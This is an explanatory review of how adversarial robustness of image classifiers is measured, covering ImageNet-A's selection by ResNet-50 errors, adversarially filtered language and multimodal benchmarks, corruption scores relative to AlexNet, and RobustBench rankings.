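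Hendrycks and colleagues justify the word "adversarial" with Goodfellow's definition, which depends on the attacker's intention and not on whether the image was altered. They therefore treat selecting photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies as an attack, in place of perturbing images. The 15% limit on confidence in the correct class extends the analogy, since a successful attack also tends to leave that confidence low. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of Hendrycks's co-authors, also uses a more neutral name, "hard-negative examples".

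The word "adversarial" fits ImageNet-A best when the network being tested is ResNet-50, because ResNet-50's mistakes were used to select the photographs. When AlexNet gets them wrong, the most one can say is that ResNet-50's errors transferred to it. Defences against perturbations don't necessarily improve accuracy on these photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on adversarially perturbed images scored 1.68% on ImageNet-A, slightly less than the 2.17% of one trained normally.

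### How far the errors transfer

The test restricts predictions to its 200 classes, which *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) describes as setting the outputs for the other 800 to zero. Random guessing would therefore score 0.5%. Most classifiers score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 1.12% |
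| ResNet-18 | 1.15% |
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| ResNet-34 | 1.87% |
| VGG-19 | 2.11% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32 × 8d) | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Because the photographs were selected from those ResNet-50 got wrong, another network's error rate on them is the rate at which ResNet-50's selected errors transfer to it. AlexNet gets 98.2% of them wrong, and even DeiT-base, a vision transformer without convolutions, gets 71.8% wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with adversarial perturbations, which Su and colleagues found to transfer mostly between networks of the same family.

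The contrast is less striking than it looks. An attacker tailors a perturbation to one network's weaknesses on one image, whereas a photograph that two networks misclassify on all ten crops is probably hard for most networks. AlexNet also gets 43% of ordinary ImageNet photographs wrong, so it would have failed on many of these even if ResNet-50 had not. But if the two networks' errors were unrelated, AlexNet should have got about half of the 7,500 photographs right, and it got 133.

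### What the filter does to a comparison

A test set built from one network's errors can give different scores to networks that are equally accurate. Suppose networks A, B and C each misclassify 100 of the same 1,000 photographs. B has a similar design to A and shares 90 of its errors, while C has a different design and shares 60. If A's 100 errors become the test set, A scores 0%, B 10% and C 40%. C looks much more robust than the others, but only because it shares fewer of A's errors. If the test set were built from C's errors instead, C would score 0% and A 40%.

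ResNet-50 shows how large this effect is for a real network. A standard pretrained copy, presumably one of those used to select the images, scores 0.00% on ImageNet-A, while the newly trained copy scores 2.17%. The two have the same architecture, so the gap comes mainly from the selection. AlexNet scores 1.77%, so whether it looks more or less robust than ResNet-50 depends on which copy it is compared with.

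ResNet-18 also scores below AlexNet, although it is clearly more accurate on ordinary photographs. It may share more of the filtering network's errors because both are ResNets. The evidence for that is thin, though, because SqueezeNet isn't a ResNet and does just as badly.

The filter favours an old baseline in another way. ResNet-50 gets right many of the ordinary photographs that AlexNet gets wrong, and the first round of filtering discards all of them. The test therefore leaves out most of the photographs that make AlexNet less accurate than ResNet-50.

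This filtering probably explains a kink in plots of accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that the kink comes at the accuracy of ResNet-50 and is largely an artefact of the filtering. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 differ mainly on photographs that the filter removed, so they all score close to zero. A more accurate network must correctly classify some photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, and ImageNet-A consists entirely of those. The test therefore hides differences between older networks and magnifies those between newer ones.

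Among newer networks, it is hard to tell real improvement from a different pattern of errors. DeiT-small, a transformer, scores about 19%, while Res2Net-50, which has a similar number of weights, scores 14.6%. DeiT-small could be ahead partly because it has less in common with ResNet-50, the network used to filter the images. But its training also included Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and Mixup alone raised a ResNet-50 from 2.2% to 6.6%, a gain about as large as the gap between DeiT-small and Res2Net-50. Networks related to the filtering network can also make progress, since ResNet-152 scores almost three times as high as the newly trained ResNet-50.

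### Removing the background

Networks' errors on ImageNet-A don't seem to come from one fault that a network could easily learn to avoid. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of the dataset's photographs, it still classified less than 2% of the rest correctly. They list several causes of the errors, including reliance on colour, texture and familiar backgrounds. For example, a network trained on many photographs of hummingbirds at feeders may label any feeder a hummingbird.

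In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that backgrounds mattered more than researchers had assumed. In ImageNet-A, the object is often small, surrounded by clutter or somewhere unusual, such as a stingray lying on a beach. They mapped which parts of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet-A photographs most influenced a ResNeXt-50's answer. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, the influential area did not overlap the object.

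They then asked ten volunteers to draw a box around the object in every photograph, and cropped each photograph to its box. The volunteers dropped 127 photographs that showed several kinds of object or nothing recognisable as the labelled object, including one labelled "ambulance" that contained no ambulance. The last column below gives the net share of each network's errors that cropping removed.

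| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% | 26% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% | 31% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2% | 38.0% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% | 27% |

The ResNet-50 row is the least reliable evidence about backgrounds. The filter removed every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so its score started at zero and almost any change to the photographs would raise it. Enlarging the input without cropping raised it to 3.9%. The other networks were not used for the filtering, and most of them gained about as much from cropping as ResNet-50 did.

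Cropping also makes the object larger, because the network stretches every crop to a fixed input size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on crops that kept the object at roughly its original size. Accuracy reached 16.9%, so they attribute about two thirds of the gain to removing the background and the rest to enlarging the object. Size mattered most for small objects. In one group of 868, doubling the input size raised accuracy from 7.6% to 27.5%.

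An object detector, which finds objects and draws boxes around them without human help, gave a smaller improvement. Accuracy rose from 44.7% to 54.0% when the classifier inside it was EfficientNet-B7 trained with AdvProp, a method that adds attacked images to the training data. AdvProp had already raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by more than six points. Training on attacked images can therefore help on ImageNet-A, even though the defended ResNet-50 did slightly worse than an ordinary one.

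Between 69% and 82% of each network's errors remained after cropping, so background and size are important causes but explain well under half of the failures. Such failures also do not show that a network is unstable under small changes. A network that uses the surrounding beach to identify a stingray has learned a poor rule for recognising stingrays, which is a problem of accuracy.

Li and colleagues then built a second test set, ImageNet-A-Plus, from photographs in which the object was reasonably large. They discarded any that ResNet-50 recognised once cropped, and trimmed the backgrounds of the remaining 3,286. ResNet-50 therefore scored zero again, while EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.6%. Two people who had first shown at least 90% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. Networks also did worse on the photographs that one or both people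 missed. Filtering by a network's mistakes had evidently selected some images that are hard for both people and networks.

Low scores on ImageNet-A are also specific to a certain period. In their comparison, Li and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet alone still scored below 55%, but they note that a larger network, EfficientNet-L2, had already reached 83.7% in 2020 with additional training data. This is not far below the estimate of 90% for people.

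### Changing the network that does the filtering

One could test the filter's influence directly by building the same test set several times, each time using a different network to discard the easy examples. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this for language in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtering four existing tests of reading and common sense separately with each of 18 language models.

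The AFLite method trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the text. It removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the rest. The models under test were trained separately, so none was tested on a set that an identical copy of itself had been used to filter.

Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest model had filtered the test, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

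The ranking of the models changed with the filter. When the filtering model and the tested model came from the same pretrained base, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose. Tests that people had written to fool a particular model showed a similar bias. On two rounds of one such test, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large, which the writers had been trying to fool, scored clearly below it.

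Some of this instability is unavoidable. If all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few answers can move a model several places in the ranking. On the two tests of common sense, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues also found that filtering left a larger share of examples on which the human labellers had disagreed. Combining several filtering models might reduce the bias against any one of them, but not the share of disputed examples, which rose whichever model was used to filter. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to judge how difficult the test is.

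ImageNet-A may be fairer than these language tests because its errors transfer widely, even to networks much weaker than ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that errors often don't transfer this way in language. But ImageNet-A may also be less fair, because its selection is more extreme and used only one architecture. AFLite removes the easy examples and keeps the intermediate ones, whereas ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest.

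### Humanity's First Exam

Some tests of general-purpose AI models are also built from questions that models got wrong. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in early 2025. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its organisers rejected every question that a leading model could answer, which is why models scored low on it at its release.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied a much weaker filter to easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They tried each new question four times on each of five models and kept it if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They then wrote variants of each question, each of which also had to cause at least one failure, and dropped questions that fewer than three out of four people could answer. After further checks, 544 questions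 remained, in 136 groups of four. More than half include an image.

None of the 18 models in the main comparison was used for filtering, and 16 of them came out after the questions were complete. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. These scores are much higher than the near-zero scores on ImageNet-A, partly because newer models are better and partly because a filter that requires one wrong answer in 20 keeps many questions that models usually get right.

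The top five models did worse when Kelly and colleagues required consistency. A model passed a group only if it answered all four versions correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in all. The average fell to 85.8%. It would have fallen to about 60% if wrong answers had been independent, but models tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.5% correctly on all four, so nearly all its mistakes were repeatable, like those of an image classifier.

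The stricter score also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency. The stricter score can change the models' order too. GPT-6.1 Sol is slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on a single try and slightly behind it on consistency, although both gaps are within the margin of error.

As with ImageNet-A, different models fail on many of the same items. In one group of questions about spatial arrangement, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused few problems. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. People found the picture questions easiest and the questions on logic and arithmetic harder, roughly the reverse of the models' results.

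Using new models for the comparison removes the most obvious unfairness, but related models were used for the filtering. By the time the variants were complete, the panel had included three Gemini models from Google, three Claude models from Anthropic and only one GPT model from OpenAI. If related models tend to make the same errors, as Phang and colleagues found, this mix would favour OpenAI's models, which took three of the top four places. However, those models may just be better at the task, and one of OpenAI's smaller models came second to last. Filtering the original questions again with equal numbers of models from each company would help distinguish between the two explanations.

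## Does the choice change which architecture looks more robust?

A network that is much more robust than another usually stays ahead whether or not ordinary mistakes count as adversarial. The order can change when two networks have similar scores, or when one of them gets about half of all unaltered images wrong, as AlexNet nearly does on ImageNet.

### AlexNet against 17 later networks

The 2018 study by Su and colleagues is the best-known evidence that newer networks are less robust. They drew 1,000 ImageNet validation images at random and, for each of 18 networks, discarded the images it misclassified. Judging by the networks' accuracies, that left about 570 images for AlexNet and 830 for NASNet, the most accurate of the 18 at 82.7%. Because the stronger attacks nearly always succeeded, they compared the size of the attacks' changes to the images instead of attack success rates.

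AlexNet needed the largest changes. For a gradient attack with many small steps, they fitted the line

distance = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(share of images misclassified),

where the distance is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. It comes to 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet. Halving a network's natural errors lowers the distance by 0.020, which is more than half of AlexNet's total.

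The line is weaker evidence than it looks, because Su and colleagues fitted it to only six of the 18 networks. These six form the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other network beats any of them on both accuracy and robustness. A line through such networks has to slope downwards, since any network that another beat on both was left out, so only the steepness of the slope is informative.

The other 12 networks include MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for phones. It is 59.1% accurate, only 2.2 points more than AlexNet, but was among the easiest to fool. The two networks make almost the same number of natural errors, so those errors can't explain the difference in robustness. An even smaller MobileNet, the least accurate of the 18 at 41.5%, was also less robust than AlexNet, so low accuracy alone doesn't make a network robust. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks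 tended to be both more accurate and slightly more robust to changes measured per pixel.

Counting natural errors as distances of zero multiplies an architecture's mean distance by its clean accuracy, so we can use the fitted line to estimate roughly whether AlexNet would still come first.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean distance, natural errors left out | Mean distance, natural errors as zeros |
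|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| VGG 19 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| VGG 16 | 71.5% | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 77.8% | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4% | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 0.011 | 0.009 |

AlexNet stays first when natural errors are counted, but its lead over NASNet shrinks from 3.4 times to 2.3 times. The lead is smaller on CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on the distance without running an attack. On the fitted line, AlexNet's CLEVER score is about twice NASNet's when natural errors are left out and about 1.3 times NASNet's when they are counted.

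At a small enough budget, NASNet would still have the higher robust accuracy, because it starts almost 26 points ahead. Average distances aren't enough to determine the budget at which the other architecture would overtake it.

### The 327 images that every network gets right

AlexNet still looks more robust than NASNet when both are tested on the same images. Su and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 327 images that all 18 networks classify correctly, and they report the same trends and conclusions. For an attack that looks for the smallest Euclidean change, the line fitted to these images gives AlexNet a distance about six times NASNet's. Different test images are therefore not the main reason for AlexNet's lead, even though NASNet's original set included many harder images that were dropped from AlexNet's because AlexNet got them wrong.

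Their formula for the other attack is less useful. It is identical to the one they give for a separate experiment in which the attack had to force the least likely label, so one of the two is probably a misprint.

The control is also limited because the 327 images are easy for every network. The MobileNet with 41.5% accuracy alone restricts the set to about 415 images, and the other 17 networks remove only about 90 more. For NASNet, the 327 images are roughly 40% of its correct answers. The experiment therefore compares stability only on images that even a very weak classifier recognises.

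Comparing the networks only on images they all classify correctly can't settle whether natural errors should count, because it excludes the images in dispute. At least 260 or so of the 1,000 images must be ones that NASNet gets right and AlexNet gets wrong. Counting natural errors puts NASNet ahead on every one of these, since AlexNet's distance there is zero, but someone who leaves natural errors out would say that AlexNet has no correct answer to test.

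It also doesn't remove other differences between the networks. They take images of different sizes, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a given change per pixel does more harm in a larger image. Su and colleagues tried to correct for size by dividing Euclidean distances by the number of pixels. But the Euclidean length of an evenly spread change grows only with the square root of that number, so their correction makes networks with larger inputs look more fragile than they are.

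### Corruption scores measured against AlexNet

A similar dispute arises when images are damaged without an attacker. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. They scored each network in two ways, one of which subtracts its error rate on the uncorrupted images.

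Let E(f, s, c) be the share of images that network f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [sum over s of E(f, s, c)] / [sum over s of E(AlexNet, s, c)].

Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the harsher corruptions from dominating the result. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any other baseline would work. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over the 15 kinds of corruption, as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

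The relative version subtracts each network's error on clean images first:

Relative CE(f, c) = [sum over s of (E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean))] / [sum over s of (E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean))].

| Network | Natural errors | Mean corruption error | Relative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
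| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 looks 23% better than AlexNet on the first score and 5% worse on the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that from AlexNet to ResNet, robustness to corruption "in itself has barely changed", and that most of the apparent gain comes from better accuracy. Some later designs are more robust. DenseNet-121, for example, makes more natural errors than ResNet-50 but does better on both scores.

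That conclusion depends on subtracting rather than dividing. A network with 56.5% clean accuracy can't lose more than 56.5 points, while ResNet-50 can lose up to 76.1. Averaging the published error rates over all 15 corruptions gives the following:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Average accuracy on corrupted images | 21.1% | 39.0% |
| Points lost | 35.4 | 37.1 |
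| Points lost as a share of clean accuracy | 63% | 49% |

The last row is the closest equivalent of an attack success rate, and by that measure ResNet-50 is clearly the more robust network. There are at least two ways to leave natural errors out of the score, and the two in the bottom rows rank the networks in opposite orders.

The last row understates the loss, because corruption occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared this estimate with the true rate on initially correct images for 36 networks and 19 kinds of altered image, and found it 3.1 points too low on average. AlexNet has more wrong answers that could turn right, so the true gap between it and ResNet-50 is probably a little larger than 14 points.

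The relative score also gives most weight to the corruptions that raise AlexNet's error least. Brightening the images raises it by only 13.0 points, while impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured dots over the picture, raises it by 48.8. One extra point of error from brightness therefore adds almost four times as much to another network's score as one from impulse noise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second benchmark that, like the prediction-change definition, does not depend on whether answers are correct. It measures how often a network's answer changes between consecutive frames of short sequences in which a picture gradually shifts, tilts or brightens. ResNet-50's answers changed 58% as often as AlexNet's. When a picture slid sideways one pixel at a time, for example, AlexNet changed its answer in 11.0% of steps and ResNet-50 in about 4.8%.

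By this measure, stability improved a great deal after AlexNet. Natural errors may still contribute to the gap if AlexNet is least confident on the pictures it misclassifies.

### Reversals on a public leaderboard

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for changes of up to 8/255 ranks networks by robust accuracy. In April 2026 it had 99 entries, including one ordinary network for comparison. In the table below, the share of correct answers kept is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Most of the networks listed are WideResNets, which are ResNets with more filters in each layer. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width.

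| Position | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 78.7% |
| 8 | ResNet-152 with WideResNet-70-16 | 95.23% | 68.06% | 71.5% |
| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 73.5% |
| 91 | WideResNet-34-10 | 91.51% | 34.22% | 37.4% |
| 92 | five-layer convolutional network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 73.0% |

Entries 8 and 9 swap places if natural errors don't count. Entry 8 combines an accurate network with a defended one, and a third network adjusts the mixture. On the 10,000 test images, entry 8 makes 477 natural errors and entry 9 makes 784. Attacks cause errors on another 2,717 images for entry 8 and 2,443 for entry 9. Counting both kinds of error, entry 8 fails on 33 fewer images.

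Differences in how networks are tested can easily outweigh such a small gap. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) retests several leaderboard networks, including entry 9, on a quarter of the test images and with three of the usual four attacks. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, which is more than the third of a point separating entries 8 and 9.

Reversals of this kind are common but mostly minor. Among the top 20 entries, five of the 19 neighbouring pairs swap when the networks are ranked by the share of correct answers they keep, but the top five stay in the same order.

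Entry 92 moves much further. It is a five-layer network from 2020, trained so that its robustness could be proved mathematically, and it is the closest entry on the list to an AlexNet-style baseline in size and accuracy. It ranks 92nd on robust accuracy, 11th on the share of correct answers kept, and first of all 99 on points lost, the measure that made AlexNet look better than ResNet-50. An attack lowers its accuracy by only 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the list's top entry.

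A weak attack can't be the reason, because the proof shows that the network stays correct on at least 32.24% of the test images under any attack within the budget. It therefore keeps between 72.1% and 73.0% of its correct answers, but it classifies fewer than half of the images correctly even without an attack.

Harder datasets leave more room for such reversals. Based on the averages Bunzel reports for defended networks, natural errors make up about 27% of all failures on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, about 49% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, and 50% on ImageNet.

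### Small baselines on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

New designs aren't always more accurate than the AlexNet-style baseline they are compared with. *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhao and Cho, 2018) uses a baseline with six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Its new design finds the five or ten stored images most similar to the input, blends their features, and classifies the blend. The idea is that an altered image will still resemble ordinary images of the same thing.

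The version with ten stored images and an extra training step had lower clean accuracy than the baseline on both small datasets. The attack below is the one-step gradient attack. Its strength corresponds to a Euclidean length of about 0.55 on CIFAR-10, which is close to the customary limit, and about 0.78 on SVHN.

| | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, new design | SVHN, baseline | SVHN, new design |
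|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack | 85.2% | 80.8% | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 14.1% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 68.7% |
| Correct answers kept | 16.5% | 65.6% | 44.1% | 74.3% |

Counting natural errors works against the new design here, but it wins on both scores anyway.

The choice of attack is a bigger concern than the choice of score. The attacker in this test never sees the stored images and can only try to mislead the lookup. Zhao and Cho also attacked the classifier directly, which did more damage on CIFAR-10, although the new design stayed ahead of the baseline. The lookup was still hidden from the attacker in that test, and no gradient passes through it. Zhao and Cho acknowledge that this probably contributes to the robustness they measured. An attack built around the lookup might have done much more damage.

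Zhao and Cho kept both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although the baseline's natural error was 15% on the first and 4.5% on the second. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) also uses both datasets. It attacks only images that the network classified correctly, to "eliminate the influence of standard generalization", and reports the share that stay correct.

Accuracy under attack is still a common score for small datasets. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) fine-tunes pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and SVHN. MobileNet's highest accuracy under attack ranged from 17.0% to 96.1%, and ResNet's from 22.4% to 77.4%. The two architectures can't be ranked from ranges this wide, because they combine results from easy and hard datasets, and from networks that make few natural errors and networks that may make many.

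### Transformers and newer convolutional networks

Most recent comparisons are between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks, adding 50 million synthetic images to the training set. They compared the transformers' robust accuracy with that of the best WideResNet of the time, which had used the same number of synthetic images.

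| Network | Passes through the training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 76.2% |
| ViT-B/2 (transformer) | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 75.6% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger transformer) | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% | 76.2% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% | 76.4% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 78.3% |

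With equal training, the smaller transformer has higher robust accuracy than the WideResNet but keeps a smaller share of its correct answers under attack. The larger transformer leads by more than a percentage point on robust accuracy and ties on the share kept. The claim in the title therefore depends on clean accuracy at this training length. When the transformers train for three to five times as long, they lead on both scores.

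The longest-trained transformer also has a higher robust accuracy (74.97%) than the network at the top of the April 2026 leaderboard (73.71%). But the leaderboard network, a WideResNet trained with 300 million synthetic images, keeps a slightly larger share of its correct answers under attack, 78.7% against 78.3%. Whether the best transformer or the best WideResNet looks more robust therefore depends on which score is used.

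The score can influence a comparison before it begins, because researchers use the score to tune their networks. TRADES, the defence in this study, has a setting β, and a higher β gives more weight to stability. Wu and colleagues tried five values of β on the smaller transformer.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 75.6% |
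| 4 | 94.07% | 71.06% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% | 76.0% |
| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% | 76.0% |

They chose 3, which has the highest robust accuracy. Someone tuning for the share of correct answers kept would have chosen 5 or 6. The smaller transformer would then have come closer to the WideResNet on that score. The differences are small and another training run might shift them, but a network tuned for one score is at some disadvantage when judged by the other.

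On ImageNet, the gaps between architectures are often too wide for the choice to matter. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares defended networks with human judgments. It first checks four of the networks on 1,000 ImageNet images with changes of up to 4/255.

| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
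|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 71.0% | 42.2% | 40.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 78.8% | 60.1% | 23.7% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 79.7% | 62.3% | 21.8% |

Both scores give the same order, which is also the order of clean accuracy.

Neither score shows that architecture causes the difference in robustness. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L have more than four times as many weights as ResNet-101. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule, while the other three models trained for 300 passes through the data, with more heavily altered images. Bai and colleagues controlled for size and training in an earlier experiment, summarised in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), by giving a small transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar size the same training. The two models' robustness to attack was indistinguishable,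 although the transformer still did better on corrupted images and on ImageNet-A.

The 36 networks in Zimmerli and colleagues' study span a much wider range of training set sizes, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The study scores networks by attack success rate, but its attacks are visible changes, such as geometric patterns laid over the picture, corruptions and artistic styles, so the results don't apply directly to small perturbations.

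DINOv2-G, a large transformer trained on unlabelled but carefully selected images, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 10.3%. ResNet-50 was among the most vulnerable. Across all the networks, ten times as much training data was associated with a rate about 3 percentage points lower, and ten times as many weights with a rate about 13 points lower. Since larger networks also tended to have more data, the 3-point difference partly reflects size. Architecture and training method also seem to matter, because Swinv2-L had a rate of 16.8% despite using far less data than many of its rivals.

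Defensive training can affect measured robustness far more than architecture or the choice of score. Djilani and colleagues found that one of the strongest black-box attacks succeeded 87.4% of the time against an undefended ImageNet network and 2.2% of the time against one with a defence from 2020. Among networks with the same kind of defence, they found that architecture and size made only a limited difference. Comparing a defended network with an undefended one will therefore usually favour the same network under either score, and will provide very little evidence about their architectures.

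## Measuring dataset difficulty apart from vulnerability to attack

Hard or badly labelled images cause natural errors, which lower a network's robust accuracy before any attack begins. A score that measures vulnerability alone should remove this effect. One way to check is to train the same architecture on an easy dataset and a hard one, adjust for the difference in clean accuracy, and see whether the networks still differ in robustness.

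### The area under the curve, divided by clean accuracy

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, did this with MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their ResNet50 networks reached a clean accuracy of about 99% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST networks would start well ahead on robust accuracy. To remove that lead, they measured accuracy at a series of perturbation budgets and divided the area under the resulting curve by clean accuracy:

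R = [area under f(ε) between 0 and ε₁] / [f(0) × ε₁].

Here f(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε, so f(0) is clean accuracy, and ε₁ is the largest budget tested. R is in effect the average share of correct answers that a network keeps over all budgets up to ε₁. Suppose an MNIST network with 99% clean accuracy and a CIFAR-10 network with 80% both lose half their correct answers at every budget above zero. Their average accuracies under attack are 49.5% and 40%, but R is 0.5 for both.

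Kunhardt and colleagues trained three architectures: LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989; ResNet50; and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units. They trained 20 copies of each on each dataset. Each MNIST copy had the same random starting weights as one of the CIFAR-10 copies, so that lucky starting weights could not explain a difference between the datasets. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels so that identical networks could take both kinds of image. They used the one-step gradient attack, with limits of up to 0.3 on the change to each pixel value.

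| Architecture | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.139 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 | 0.034 |

The CIFAR-10 networks are far more vulnerable than the MNIST networks, even after correcting for clean accuracy. The dataset matters more than the architecture, since the worst MNIST score is more than twice the best CIFAR-10 score.

Kunhardt and colleagues justify using a one-step attack, which is weak, on the grounds that their networks had no defences to get past. Their main result doesn't seem to depend on this choice. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used a ten-step attack on ordinary, undefended networks. Two MNIST networks kept 60% and 86% of their correct answers at a budget of 0.1, while a CIFAR-10 network kept none at a budget of 0.031.

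### Where the correction fails

Dividing by clean accuracy is misleading when two datasets have different numbers of classes. If an attack reduces a network with 90% clean accuracy to guessing, it keeps 56% of its accuracy on a dataset with two classes but only 11% on one with ten. For such cases, Kunhardt and colleagues suggest d′, a measure from signal detection theory that allows for guessing. Their comparison avoids the problem because MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes.

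Having the same number of classes does not fully solve the problem. A program that answers "truck" to every CIFAR-10 picture never loses its 10% accuracy, so its R is a perfect 1. A milder form of this effect may have influenced the experiment. On CIFAR-10, all three architectures had their highest R after a single pass through the training data. ResNet50's R was 0.222 then and 0.139 after full training. One possible reason is that an attack that reduces a network to guessing leaves it with 10% accuracy, which is a quarter of the original if its clean accuracy was 40% but only an eighth if it was 80%. On MNIST, however, R was higher after full training than after one pass.

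R also depends on the range of budgets. The upper limit of 0.3 is almost ten times the customary limit for CIFAR-10, and only two of the eight nonzero budgets were within the customary limit. The low scores are also less precise than they look. Kunhardt and colleagues joined their measurements with straight lines, so even a network that got every image wrong at every nonzero budget would have an R of about 0.02. The fully connected network's R of 0.034 on CIFAR-10 is not much above that.

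### Digits and objects in the same picture

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ both in their images and in what the network has to recognise. To separate these two differences, Kunhardt and colleagues averaged an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph pixel by pixel, so that one picture might show a faint 7 over a faint truck. They trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object.

| Architecture | R when naming the digit | R when naming the object |
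|---|---|---|
| LeNet | about 0.25 | 0.087 |
| ResNet50 | 0.296 | 0.084 |
| Fully connected | 0.150 | 0.023 |

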